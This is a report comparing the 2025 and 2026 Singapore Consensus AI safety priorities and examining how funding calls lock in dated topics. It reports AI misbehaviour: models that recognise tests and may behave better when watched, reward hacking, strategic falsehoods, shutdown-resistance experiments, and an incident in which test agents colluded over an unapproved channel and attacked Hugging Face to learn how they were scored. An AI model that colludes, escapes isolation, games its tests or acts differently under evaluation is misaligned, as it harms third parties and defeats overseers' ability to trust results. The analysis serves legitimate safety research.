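Researchers have therefore started to score what agents do in simulated environments. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses Agent-SafetyBench, which has 349 environments and about 2,000 tasks. Some tasks are harmful, some are harmless, and others have both a safe and an unsafe way to finish. Counting refusals is useless for that last group, because an agent that refuses a legitimate task has also failed. The project trains agents to make an explicit safety decision before they act, and another language model judges which of two attempts was safer. People then don't have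 to label every step, but Guo and colleagues found that a model-based judge is easier to exploit than a fixed rule.

In 2026, developers have ways to limit an agent's permissions and record its actions, but Bengio and colleagues describe the risks of many agents working together as a subject of ongoing research.

### Tests that a model can recognise

All four changes make researchers more dependent on tests, and models have become better at recognising when they are being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. It matters because a safety test is valid only if the model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use.

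A test score could understate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognises some test cases and behaves better in them. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *d* of real cases, recognises a share *r* of test cases, and never misbehaves in a case it recognises. The measured rate will then be (1 − *r*) × *d*. If the measured rate is 1% and the model recognises 80% of test cases, the true rate is 5%. In practice nobody knows *r* with much confidence, and a model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

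Early evidence that models can recognize tests came from individual models. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 could identify tests of its alignment and often state their purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models detect tests better, following a power law in which each doubling of model size multiplies the ability by the same factor. That study covered only a few families of downloadable models, so it is weak evidence about whether the law holds for the largest commercial ones.

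*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of six models. The classifier's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary one, was above 0.7 on all six models, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. That is well short of perfect, and the classifier may have picked up differences in style that don't affect what a model does. Whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is therefore a separate research question.

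Developers have begun to report evaluation awareness, but their reports are hard to compare because some measure what a model represents internally and others measure what it writes or does. Researchers need common measures, more realistic tests, and checks on how models behave after release. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in October 2025 that the real-world implications of evaluation awareness were still unclear. By the following February, the International AI Safety Report listed it among the reasons testing before release had become harder.

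### Problems that the shift left in place

Some reasoning models resist jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content its developer has forbidden, better than earlier models did. On StrongREJECT, a test of jailbreak resistance, GPT-4o scored 0.22 and o1-preview scored 0.84. OpenAI credited the improvement partly to teaching the model its safety rules and how to reason about them. But Guo and colleagues, who developed R1, found that it remained open to jailbreaks and rated its safety as moderate, about level with GPT-4o's. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that users could still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request.

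Models also still make things up. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems but correctly answered only 30.1% of SimpleQA's short factual questions. Working longer on a problem does not give a model facts it never learned. An agent's false belief can now lead to a wrong action, so research on reliability has become more valuable, though its central problem is much the same.

Many valuable tasks have no answer that a program can check. For writing and general conversation, Guo and colleagues still relied on data from people and on models of human preferences. In the last stage of R1's training, they used the preference reward for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps because they had found that using it longer could lead to reward hacking. Before o1-preview, a leading problem in safety research was how to get a model to do what people want when nobody can write down a rule for it. The new training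 methods have made the most progress on tasks where that problem does not arise.

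## What the Singapore Consensus revised between 2025 and 2026

Much the same group produced both editions of the *Singapore Consensus*, so comparing them shows what these experts revised after 14 months of new evidence. The 2025 edition (Song, Xue and colleagues) divided three main areas into 13 sections. The 2026 edition (Bengio and colleagues) also has 13 sections, under four areas, but two of the old sections have no direct successor and some of the new ones expand single paragraphs from the 2025 edition.

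### Sorting the topics

The table below sorts 23 topics. A topic qualifies if at least one edition gives it a numbered heading or a label in bold type. Its level is a passing mention, a labelled paragraph, a numbered section or a main area. A reader can repeat the sorting with these rules:

- Unchanged: the topic has the same level in both editions.
- More weight: the topic rose at least one level, or the 2026 executive summary names it as critical.
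- New: the 2025 edition contains no request for work on it.
- Merged or dropped: the topic fell at least one level. It is merged if the 2026 main report still asks for the work somewhere, and dropped if not.
- Premise changed: the 2026 edition has a different statement of fact about the topic, and the difference affects which research is worth doing. This label can go with any of the others.

| Topic | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Class |
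|---|---|---|---|
| Safety processes inside organisations | Section 1.4 | Section 1.2 | Unchanged |
| Secure infrastructure for outside testers | Section 1.3 | Section 1.5 | Unchanged |
| Loss-of-control risk assessment | Section 1.7 | Section 1.4 | Unchanged |
| Interpreting a model's internal activity | Section 2.3.3 | Section 2.3.3 | Unchanged |
| Truthfulness and honesty | Section 2.2.3 | Section 2.2.2 | Premise changed |
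| Choice of training data | Section 2.2.1 | Section 2.2.1 | Premise changed |
| Hardware that reports what runs on it | Paragraphs in 3.1 | Paragraph in 3.1 | Premise changed |
| Societal resilience | Section 3.3 | Area 4 | More weight |
| Open-weight models | Paragraph in 2.2.2 | Section 2.2.5 | More weight, premise changed |
| Evaluation awareness | Part of a sentence in 3.1.3 | Paragraph in 1.1, critical priority | More weight |
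| AI systems that oversee other AI | Paragraph in 3.1.3 | Paragraph in 3.2, critical priority | More weight, premise changed |
| Interaction among many agents | Paragraph in 2.3.1 | Section 2.2.7 | More weight |
| Cyber misuse | Examples in area 1 | Critical priority | More weight, premise changed |
| Developers' internal use of their own AI | None | Paragraph in 4.1 | New |
| Risk-management practices for agents | None | Companion report | New |
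| Measurement science | Section 1.5 | Requests within 1.1 | Merged |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Section 1.6 | Paragraph in 1.1 | Merged |
| Guaranteed safety by design | Section 2.2.6 | Part of 2.3.2 | Merged |
| Containment | Paragraph in 3.1.3 | Sandboxing, in 2.2.3 | Merged |
| Model editing | Section 2.2.4 | Outline of area 2 only | Dropped |
| Model organisms | Section 2.3.4 | None | Dropped |
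| Resistance to distillation | Paragraph in 2.2.2 | None | Dropped |
| Corrigibility | Paragraph in 3.1.3 | None | Dropped |

A topic's level is only a rough guide to its importance. Tests for dangerous capabilities no longer have their own section, yet Bengio and colleagues write that improving them "may be critical on the timescale of several months". Some classifications are also debatable. For example, containment counts as merged only if sandboxing, which limits what an agent can reach, covers enough of the same work.

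### Topics that gained weight

The 2025 Singapore Consensus covered societal resilience in one paragraph of five sentences. The 2026 version gives it an area with three sections, though part of the growth comes from moving the existing section on monitoring the wider AI ecosystem from the control area. The new material is mostly about responding to incidents, shifting the balance between attackers and defenders, and designing institutions for a world with many agents. The 2026 version argues for starting now because society learns resilience by practising it but gets few chances to practise, so work on today's cyberattacks is preparation for worse ones.

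The 2025 edition mentions evaluation awareness in a passage on the theory of idealised agents. The passage notes that a system's behaviour can depend on whether it infers that it is in a simulation, and that researchers had already observed this in existing systems. The problem was therefore known by April 2025, but Song and colleagues mistakenly treated it as a theoretical curiosity.

By 2026, models' awareness of being tested had affected the work of professional testers. Bengio and colleagues cite the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, which examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment. Bengio and colleagues now ask for tests with fewer cues that reveal them as tests, for monitoring of suspicious behaviour during a test, and for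 controls that future systems cannot easily evade.

Song and colleagues had treated AI oversight of other AI as a promising method. A weaker system might check a stronger one, or two strong systems might debate while a person judged. Now that developers rely on this method, Bengio and colleagues say nobody has verified that the overseers are aligned, and they call this a core research gap. They also warn that better oversight methods could help developers build systems that people cannot reliably monitor, so funding such work does not automatically make AI safer.

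Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, became a higher priority because the gap between them and the best closed models narrowed. Bengio and colleagues put that gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. A developer can block dangerous requests to a model on its own servers, but it cannot stop someone from retraining a downloaded copy.

The largest addition was a companion report on agents, which sets out ten principles. The design principles are least privilege (an agent gets only the access it needs), traceable identity and auditability. The principles for testing and deployment are validated deployment, resilience to attack, and stability when many agents interact. Those for agents in operation are runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight. The companion extends the Consensus beyond research priorities to current industry practice,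 which Bengio and colleagues describe as constantly evolving. Its advice on particular tools will probably need revision sooner than most of the main report.

### Topics that lost their place

Measurement science, or metrology, had its own section in 2025. Song and colleagues wrote that benchmarks often fail to measure what they are meant to measure, that their results may not carry over to real use, and that risk methods borrowed from insurance miss harms with no obvious price. They expected better measurement to reduce the need for large safety margins. The 2026 version keeps the requests for more reproducible benchmarks in its section on evaluations but drops the discussion of insurance methods.

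The 2026 Singapore Consensus drops the heading for measurement, which is strange timing because evaluation awareness has made test scores harder to interpret. A reader who compared only the contents pages would wrongly conclude that the measurement problem had shrunk.

Song and colleagues had asked for ways to stop outsiders from training a copy of a closed model on its answers. The 2026 consensus dropped this topic, resistance to distillation. Yet IMDA, the Singapore media development authority that helped organise both meetings, cites distillation in its *International Scientific Exchange* (2026) as one of the new training methods behind the past year's gains in capability.

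Model organisms in this field are AI systems that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, to check whether a safety method finds it. In 2025 Song and colleagues described the area as important and cited a survey that found it underrepresented. The 2026 main report does not cover it, perhaps because the area had attracted enough researchers or because the writers needed the space.

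The executive summary explains at length what the writers promoted or added, but neither it nor the main report explains any removal. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the writers dropped a problem because it was solved, because it seemed unpromising, or to shorten the report. One sentence explaining each removal would fix this.

### Facts that changed under the same heading

Several sections kept their headings although the evidence they covered had changed. In 2025, Song and colleagues reported that harmful material in training data sometimes made a model safer and sometimes less safe. By 2026 the evidence favoured filtering such material out. In one experiment, a model trained without text related to biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to learning that material later as models that developers had tried to make safe after training. The open questions are now which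 capabilities filtering works for and how to filter precisely across many languages.

The evidence on how easily safeguards can be removed also changed. Song and colleagues wrote that a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data could often undo the best safeguards in an open-weight model. The 2026 figure is several hundred steps, for the best methods of making a model forget dangerous knowledge. The two figures cover somewhat different methods, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress. Both are far too low to stop a determined attacker, so research on tamper resistance is still needed.

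In 2025, the intended hardware design was meant to let the company that owns the chips see who was running what on them. Bengio and colleagues now describe chips that can prove certain facts to a regulator or treaty partner while hiding the work from the owner unless the user agrees. An engineer working from the 2025 description might build something that AI developers would refuse to use.

Bengio and colleagues report that leading models make fewer accidental false statements, but that researchers have documented cases in which a system gave false information strategically. Training models to cite their sources helps with accidental falsehoods but probably does much less against strategic ones.

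### Text that carried over

Both editions contain the same sentence on loss of control, which reports growing evidence that AI systems have the relevant capabilities but adds that current capabilities "remain insufficient to allow a loss of control". In the 2025 edition, Song and colleagues cited the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 for this sentence. The arXiv version of the 2026 edition uses the same short citation label. The reference list entry is dated 2026 but links to the January 2025 report. Elsewhere, the writers add the year when they clearly mean the newer report.

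The citation is therefore probably a leftover. If so, a statement about current systems in July 2026 rests on evidence that ended in early December 2024, before DeepSeek released R1 and before most of today's agents existed. The source does not support the statement, but the statement may still be true. More than 100 experts had the chance to object to it in May 2026 and it stayed in the document, which is some evidence for it.

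A few lines later, Bengio and colleagues treat highly autonomous systems as an imminent concern and describe new projects in which agents earn cryptocurrency to pay for their own operation. They also cite tests of whether models can copy themselves or resist shutdown, but call the results evidence about component skills only. These passages do not contradict the old sentence, but they show that the writers updated the text around it.

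The new edition also leaves out the 2025 quotation on how widely experts differ over the likelihood of losing control. That quotation would probably have stayed accurate longer than the sentence on current capabilities, which the next model could make false.

Small errors and omissions in the 2026 edition suggest that some text survived because nobody looked at it closely, so a passage's survival is weak evidence that anyone reconsidered it. One sentence refers to section 1.6, but the chapter ends at 1.5. The outline of area 2 still lists model editing and finding loopholes in specifications, but neither topic has a section or labelled paragraph any more. The glossary has one new term, "open-weight AI model", and no entry for evaluation awareness or reasoning models.

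### The attack on Hugging Face

Soon after the 2026 edition came out, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. METR, which investigated it, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged messages and files over an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

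The official copy from Bengio and colleagues has only "July 2026" on its cover. Its reference list includes a paper from June, so the writers were still adding evidence after the May meeting. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. A report published before then could not have described what happened, but one published later in the month could have included a note, like the one Bengio added about o3 in January 2025. The version that appeared on arXiv in August has the July date and does not mention the attack in its main report. Whichever day the edition came out, its account of AI incidents was incomplete within three weeks.

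The attack does not refute the sentence on loss of control, because both editions use that term only for cases with no clear way to regain control. It lasted three days, and OpenAI then moved to contain its agents. The attack also happened during a hacking test, so it is weak evidence about how agents behave on everyday tasks such as booking a flight.

Some of the new priorities seem better justified after the attack. Bengio and colleagues had listed collusion among agents as a risk and had called loopholes in evaluations a leading concern for people who build evaluations. A funder who followed either priority in July would have had no reason to change priorities in August.

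Other parts of the edition fit the attack less well. Bengio and colleagues write that evidence of AI systems undermining control has accumulated in controlled experiments, but this attack reached a real company. In their note for policymakers, they put cyberattacks under misuse and ask for ways to detect coordinated misuse campaigns, but nobody was misusing the agents in July. The attack fits neither the misuse heading nor the loss of control heading exactly, so an official who reads only one of those sections could miss it.

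The clearest gap is in containment. The 2026 section on secure evaluation infrastructure covers protecting a developer's secrets from outside testers and the details of the test from the developer, but not keeping the tested system inside the test. In 2025, Song and colleagues had a paragraph on this subject that called secure containment a growing challenge as agents gained access to the internet. The 2026 text on sandboxing could apply, as could the principle of least privilege, but its main example is an agent that deleted a customer's code. On this one topic, the 2025 edition is a better guide to the event.

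Something similar happened with the first edition. In April 2025, the month of the first meeting, OpenAI's tests failed to catch an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, to the point of affirming some users' unhealthy behaviour. Song and colleagues had already included chatbots' tendency to pander to users, but they lacked evidence of how much harm it could do. The 2026 edition treats psychological harm as a serious and growing problem.

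### The case that staleness is overstated

A sceptic could reasonably read the table as showing mostly continuity. Of the 13 numbered sections in 2025, 11 have a direct successor in 2026, and the other two are now parts of the section on evaluations. The areas of risk assessment, development and control remain. The year's preventable incidents also support this reading, because they suggest that companies had ignored sound advice.

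Much older lists also support the sceptic. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to (negative side effects), or switch off its vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). Its owner can't check every room it cleans (scalable oversight). It might try something dangerous while learning, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), or use habits learned in an office when it works in a factory (distributional shift).

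Four of the five problems have clear counterparts in the 2026 Consensus. Reward hacking and unintended consequences share a paragraph, scalable oversight has its own, and the material on robustness covers unfamiliar situations. Only safe exploration lacks a heading, though sandboxing agents addresses part of it.

Song and colleagues also cite an older list, from 2015, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark built around verification, validity, security and control. Three of those words are still in the Consensus glossary. A 2021 list by Hendrycks and colleagues, one of the 14 documents behind the first edition, has the headings robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Systemic safety covered some of what the 2026 edition promotes as societal resilience, including the use of AI to improve cyber defence.

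This is good evidence that the main problems last. It is weaker evidence than it seems that the lists of priorities last, partly because some of the same people keep writing them. Russell and Tegmark sat on both Singapore committees, and the 2026 version is a revision of an existing text. A heading would be stronger evidence if several independent groups had arrived at it.

The more important weakness is that the number of surviving topics depends on the level of detail compared. The 13 sections of the 2025 edition contain 17 numbered subsections, and only eight of those have their own numbered successor in the 2026 edition. The others became paragraphs, were merged with a neighbour or disappeared. Broad headings such as "verification" last because almost any new problem fits under them, which also makes them little help to a researcher choosing a project.

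A heading can also stay the same while its meaning changes. In 2016, scalable oversight meant getting good behaviour from a system when people had time to check only a little of its work. In the 2026 Consensus, it mainly means using less capable AI systems to supervise more capable ones, and the urgent question is whether people can trust the supervising systems. A project designed for the 2016 problem could still be useful, but it might not address this question.

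### Lasting problems and perishable details

The sceptic is mostly right about the problems, but the factual claims, rankings and particular tests attached to them went out of date. The table separates the problems from these outdated parts for four topics.

| Lasting problem | Perishable detail | Kind | Situation by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that survive tampering with open-weight models | Dozens of training steps undo them | Claim | Several hundred steps for the best forgetting methods |
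| Preparing society for AI failures and misuse | One section under control | Ranking | A main area of its own |
| Measuring what agents can do unaided | METR's current set of tasks | Test | METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable |
| Finding out whether a model helps people plan biological attacks | Results from OpenAI's tests of o1 | Test | Newer studies exist, and several developers can no longer rule out high risk |

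The distinction is useful if readers can identify perishable statements before the next edition appears, and the wording often makes this possible. The first statements to check are those that contain a number, name a model, rank one problem above another, or use words such as "current" and "recent". To illustrate how hard it is to find dangerous behaviour before release, Song and colleagues in 2025 described a "recent" system that gave bomb-making instructions in response to Morse code, but the study they cited was from 2023. Bengio and colleagues kept the point in nearly the same words and replaced the example with a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial systems.

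These signs indicate a risk of going out of date, but some statements that show them remain true. Both editions state that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. If anything, the evidence for this is stronger in 2026, because several developers have reported the same difficulty with their own models.

The layout of the 2026 edition makes it easier to find the parts likely to go out of date. Each area begins with recent developments and the research they call for, and most sections open with short lines labelled "Updates", "Advantages" and "Challenges". SCAI described the first edition as a living document, and anyone trying to keep the second one current could start with those lines. But some of the "Updates" report only that research is continuing, and the old sentence on loss of control is in the body of its section, where a quick revision would miss it.

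A research problem can also drop off a priority list while it persists. Corrigibility is the problem of building a capable agent that lets an authorised person change its goals or shut it down. Song and colleagues traced it to a 2015 paper and explained that it is hard because an agent pursuing a goal has a reason to avoid interruption. Bengio and colleagues cite new experiments on shutdown resistance that add to the evidence that the problem is real, and their companion report includes interruptibility among its ten principles, but their main report no longer asks for research on why an agent would accept being switched off.

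## How dated priorities become fixed in funding calls

When experts revise a list of research priorities, existing grants do not change. A project funded in 2025 because it fit that year's topics may run until 2028, whatever newer lists contain. Funders may also repeat old topics in new calls out of habit. Either can lead to anchoring, in which an earlier list of topics continues to influence funding decisions after the reasons for it have changed.

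Three funders have published enough about their calls to trace a topic from the list to the finished project. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies, and new partners later raised the total to £27 million. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical AI safety research in early 2025 and expected to spend about $40 million. Schmidt Sciences issued one call in April 2025 and another in 2026.

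### Choosing the topics

A few staff members usually draft a funding call's topic list, and they know some fields better than others. For Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), staff chose 21 research areas with help from technical advisers. The call describes the choice as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and adds that the priorities would probably change. The bias is partly practical, since reviewers judge proposals better in fields they know, but it probably also delays new areas until someone on the staff can assess them.

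Consensus documents can influence a call at this stage without anyone mentioning them. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, offers placements at Coefficient Giving in which trainees may write a section of a future call. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, writing a section usually takes a long literature review and conversations with many outside experts. Such a review would very likely turn up the Singapore Consensus or the International AI Safety Report, and some of the experts may have helped write them.

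UK AISI chose its topics in almost the opposite way to a consensus document. *The Alignment Project*, its post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, deliberately favours areas that UK AISI believes the field currently underrates. The length of each part reflects what UK AISI's own teams and collaborators had worked on, so much of the alignment material is about scalable oversight and debate. UK AISI warned applicants not to read length as a ranking and planned to fill in the other areas in later versions. Even so, it is easier to write a proposal for a topic that comes with subproblems and references, so the more detailed parts may have attracted more proposals.

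### Proposals written to fit

Open Philanthropy marked eight of its 21 areas as favourites and three as areas where it would set a high bar. It advised applicants considering several areas to avoid those three and, ideally, to pick a favourite. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which left little room to argue for different priorities.

The Alignment Project's application form tied proposals more closely to the list. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required applicants to choose the priority area their proposal mostly addressed and suggested they explain why their problem was relevant to the priorities. Proposals then had to pass all five of the reviewers' criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity to deliver.

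Of these criteria, relevance most obviously ties proposals to the call's existing priorities, but feasibility and capacity may also favour older topics. To count as feasible, a proposal needed defined objectives, a method and expected outcomes, which are easier to supply in a field that already has standard tests. To show capacity, applicants listed their five most relevant research outputs, and hardly anyone has five on a problem that appeared six months ago. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) also excludes training costs, because teams should already have the skills they need. The innovation criterion favours newer topics by rewarding new approaches, but a new approach to an old problem also satisfies it.

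UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. About seven in eight failed at the first stage, which required a short form, and 60 of the 101 that went on to submit full proposals won grants. Shortlisted applicants had about three weeks to refine their plans with a research sponsor, an expert assigned by UK AISI. The sponsor took no part in the final decision, but applicants had a strong incentive to follow the sponsor's advice about what would fit the call.

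All three funders' lists are less binding than they look. UK AISI welcomed proposals outside its list, Open Philanthropy expected to fund some work outside its 21 areas but gave priority to work inside them, and Schmidt Sciences accepted proposals that did not match its questions word for word. It would take data on how many applicants proposed work outside the lists, and how often they won funding, to tell how much less binding the lists are.

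Rejected proposals can also carry older topics into new funding rounds. UK AISI encouraged applicants rejected by its earlier grant schemes to apply to the Alignment Project, and it let unsuccessful applicants revise their proposals for future rounds. This saves researchers from wasting good work, but it also means that some proposals in a new round were designed for an older one.

### From award to final report

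After the award, the project's plan becomes part of an agreement whose terms UK AISI typically does not negotiate. Recipients must finish all activities within the agreed time, and UK AISI pays them monthly in arrears, after they report on milestones. If a team cannot complete the project, a formal review follows, and the funders may stop payments or ask for a partial refund unless the team has valid reasons. At the end, UK AISI checks whether the team has met all the agreed outcomes.

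Suppose a team promised to test how chatbots respond to harmful requests, and halfway through the project most of the risk has moved to agents. Under these rules, finishing the old test is the safe choice for the team. It could ask its sponsor for a change, since the two typically speak every month, and "valid reasons" might well cover an outdated question. But the team would have to make the case and would risk its income in doing so. The rules create this pressure, but how often researchers give in to it is a guess.

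Schmidt Sciences reviews its projects every year, which could be an opportunity to change direction. However, the organization's *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) makes funding for later years depend on progress towards the goals in the team's proposal. A team that keeps to an outdated plan can show progress more easily than one that has just replaced its goals.

Staff are harder to redirect than a computing budget. Some universities must have several years of salary in hand before they can advertise a post. Schmidt Sciences gives French law as an example and is willing to pay such salaries up front. A university that recruits a specialist for three years in effect commits itself to work that suits that specialist.

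Most of these rules exist for good reasons. A funder that spends public money has to be able to show what it paid for, and postdoctoral researchers need to know their salaries will last. Without fixed goals, a team could also excuse poor work by saying its question no longer matters.

### How old a topic is when the work ends

The formula for the age of evidence in a document can be extended to funded research. Let *a* be the age of the newest evidence behind the topic list when the call opens, *w* the wait from then until work starts, and *L* the length of the project, all in months. The evidence is then *a* + *w* months old when work starts and *a* + *w* + *L* months old when it ends, with an average age of *a* + *w* + *L*/2 over the project.

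The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025. Expressions of interest were due on 10 September and full applications on 15 October, and UK AISI planned to announce its decisions by 19 November. Successful applicants would have two weeks to sign the agreement and up to two more to start work. On that schedule, the last projects would have started in mid-December, so *w* is about 4.6 months.

The awards came later than planned. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, from DSIT, the British government department that funds UK AISI, dates them to 20 February 2026. If signing and starting took the same four weeks, projects began around 20 March, so *w* was about 7.7 months. Some teams may have heard privately and started sooner. Others may have started later because they still had to recruit people, which UK AISI allowed.

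UK AISI recommended that projects in the programme last 6 to 24 months. The table gives the age of the evidence for 6-month and 24-month projects. The first row sets *a* to zero, as if the staff had written the list on the day they published it, so it understates the true age. The second row is calculated as if a funder with the same timetable had copied its topics from the first Singapore list, whose inherited evidence ended on 5 December 2024, so *a* is 7.8 months for that evidence.

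| Source of the topics | Age at start of work | Age at end of 6-month project | Age at end of 24-month project |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's own list of July 2025 | 7.7 months | 13.7 months | 31.7 months |
| Singapore list of May 2025, inherited evidence (hypothetical) | 15.5 months | 21.5 months | 39.5 months |

Averaged over a 24-month project, UK AISI's own list is 19.7 months old and the hypothetical copy is 27.5 months old. Before work began, enough time had passed for time horizons to double once or twice. The second Singapore list came out in July 2026, about four months into a project that started in March 2026 and could run until March 2028.

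As with the production of a document, cutting a month from the wait lowers the average age twice as much as cutting a month from the project. But halving a 24-month project would still lower it by six months, nearly as much as removing the whole wait. A shorter wait can be harder on researchers. At a webinar for applicants, someone pointed out that a start within two weeks left no time to recruit, so any delay in hiring would use up project time. UK AISI replied that applicants could build recruitment into their timeline, which helps the team but makes the project longer.

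Schmidt Sciences (2026) allows more time for the work, with grants of one to three years. It published its agenda in February 2026, set a deadline of 17 May, and promised decisions in the summer. A three-year project starting in September 2026 would end in September 2029, when the agenda would be 43 months old. The agenda's average age over the project would be 25 months.

These calculations measure the age of the reasons for choosing a topic. The research may be more up to date, because a team can switch to newer models and read new papers during the project. Long projects do more harm when the grant agreement requires a particular model, test or dataset than when it sets a question to answer.

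### Where the topics came from

The table below sets out the three calls with the fullest details.

| Call | Topic list | Deadline | Decision | Project length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical AI safety research | Early 2025, 21 areas | 15 April 2025 | About two months after a full proposal | Typically 6 to 24 months |
| UK AISI, Alignment Project | July 2025, two broad goals and questions for each discipline | 10 September 2025 | Awards announced 20 February 2026 | Typically 6 to 24 months |
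| Schmidt Sciences, Science of Trustworthy AI | February 2026, three aims | 17 May 2026 | Summer 2026 | 1 to 3 years |

Open Philanthropy allowed some applications after the deadline in the table. According to its *Request for Proposals* (2025), the form stayed open until 15 July for applicants it had asked to revise their ideas, and it would consider late applications from newcomers who met a high bar. A proposal from mid-July could therefore have led to a decision in the autumn and a project that ran until late 2027 on topics from early 2025.

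Bengio and colleagues hope that the Singapore Consensus will inform research funding, but Open Philanthropy and UK AISI do not mention a consensus document when they explain how they chose their topics. Open Philanthropy credits its technical advisers. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* refers applicants who want more ideas to lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit research organisation. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) credits experts in academia, industry and non-profits, a group that could include people who worked on the Consensus.

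Open Philanthropy's main deadline passed eleven days before the first Singapore meeting, so that meeting could not have influenced the call. Schmidt Sciences closed its 2026 call on 17 May, the day before the second Singapore meeting began, so no applicant could have read the 2026 Consensus before applying. UK AISI published its topics almost three months after the first Singapore list, so the list could have influenced them, but the timing does not show that it did.

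A resemblance between a call and a consensus document would not show that the document influenced the call, because influence can also run the other way. UK AISI's Challenge Fund, an earlier scheme that opened on 5 March 2025, was a source for the first Singapore list. Some of the same people are also involved in both the consensus documents and the funded projects. One of the 60 Alignment Project grants went to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, for work on an AI system with separate components for proposing and checking hypotheses. This overlap reflects how small the field is and is not evidence that the Consensus influenced the award.

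### What changed between rounds

The best evidence on anchoring would come from comparing one funder's lists in successive rounds. Schmidt Sciences comes closest to providing this evidence, and its priorities do not look anchored. On 8 April 2025, less than seven months after OpenAI released o1-preview, its call *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) invited proposals on the safety of models that use more computing power when they answer. No consensus document had yet made this a main topic.

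The example topics in that call mixed old and new problems. On the Alignment Forum, Schmidt Sciences described adversarial robustness, scalable oversight and contamination (test material that leaks into training data) as enduring problems. It also asked for work on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, on new forms of reward hacking, and on safe exploration. Applicants could choose either kind of problem or combine them.

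By 2026 Schmidt Sciences had replaced this single theme with a research agenda that has three aims. The first, according to its LessWrong post, is to characterise and forecast misalignment, including why safety-trained models still learn goals that fail in unfamiliar conditions. The agenda's questions guide the scope of the call for one year only. The funder changed its theme within about ten months, but it moved from a recent development to a problem that researchers had already listed in 2016, so a reader who saw only the 2026 call might mistake the choice for anchoring.

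UK AISI also changed topics between schemes. UK AISI's *Grants* describes the Challenge Fund as supporting work on four security challenges, with examples such as cyberattacks and attempts to bypass safeguards, while the Alignment Project covers how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions and how to build systems that do not attempt them. Because the two programmes have different purposes, this change in topics is weaker evidence than a second round of either would be. UK AISI also revised the Challenge Fund's priority areas to match its own research agenda while the fund was still open.

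That second round has not happened. In February 2026, UK AISI expected to reopen the Alignment Project in the summer. By August, its web page *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though UK AISI still expected to run other academic grants. The improved topic list that UK AISI had planned therefore has no call to go with it, and the programme's only projects are those chosen from the July 2025 list. Without a second round, the programme avoids repeating old topics but also puts no new money into new ones.

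Open Philanthropy's list of 21 areas was still on Coefficient Giving's website in July 2026, with the same favourites. The call had closed a year earlier and the page is a record of it, so the unchanged list does not show that the staff still hold the same views or would fund the same work.

New topics can also get their own funding calls. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation between AI systems, announced a fund with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency for research on large groups of interacting agents. The foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* gives the spread of agents with different owners as the reason. The 2026 Singapore Consensus also gave interaction among agents more weight. Both groups could have been reacting to the same products, so the similarity does not show that either followed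 the other.

### Reasons to keep a topic

A funder may repeat a topic because the problem remains. Scalable oversight has been a listed problem since 2016, and both UK AISI and Schmidt Sciences included it in their 2025 calls. Nobody has solved it, so its reappearance alone is not evidence of inertia.

Some work also needs a long commitment. Open Philanthropy argued in its call that fundamental research in any field often takes many years, or even decades, to lead to usable techniques. A funder that changed its topics every year to follow the latest models would struggle to support such work. Two of the three projects that UK AISI describes in its announcement depend little on which models are current. One, by Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues, applies the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. The other, by Eva Silverstein and Surya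 Ganguli of Stanford, tests a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. For projects like these, an age of 30 months at completion is not much of a problem.

A funder's list of priorities can be more current than a consensus document. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy was asking for tests of whether models could hide dangerous behaviour during evaluations, and it warned that future systems might learn to tell a test from a real opportunity to cause harm. The Singapore group did not make this problem a critical priority until 2026, so a funder that waited for the experts to agree would have started on it later.

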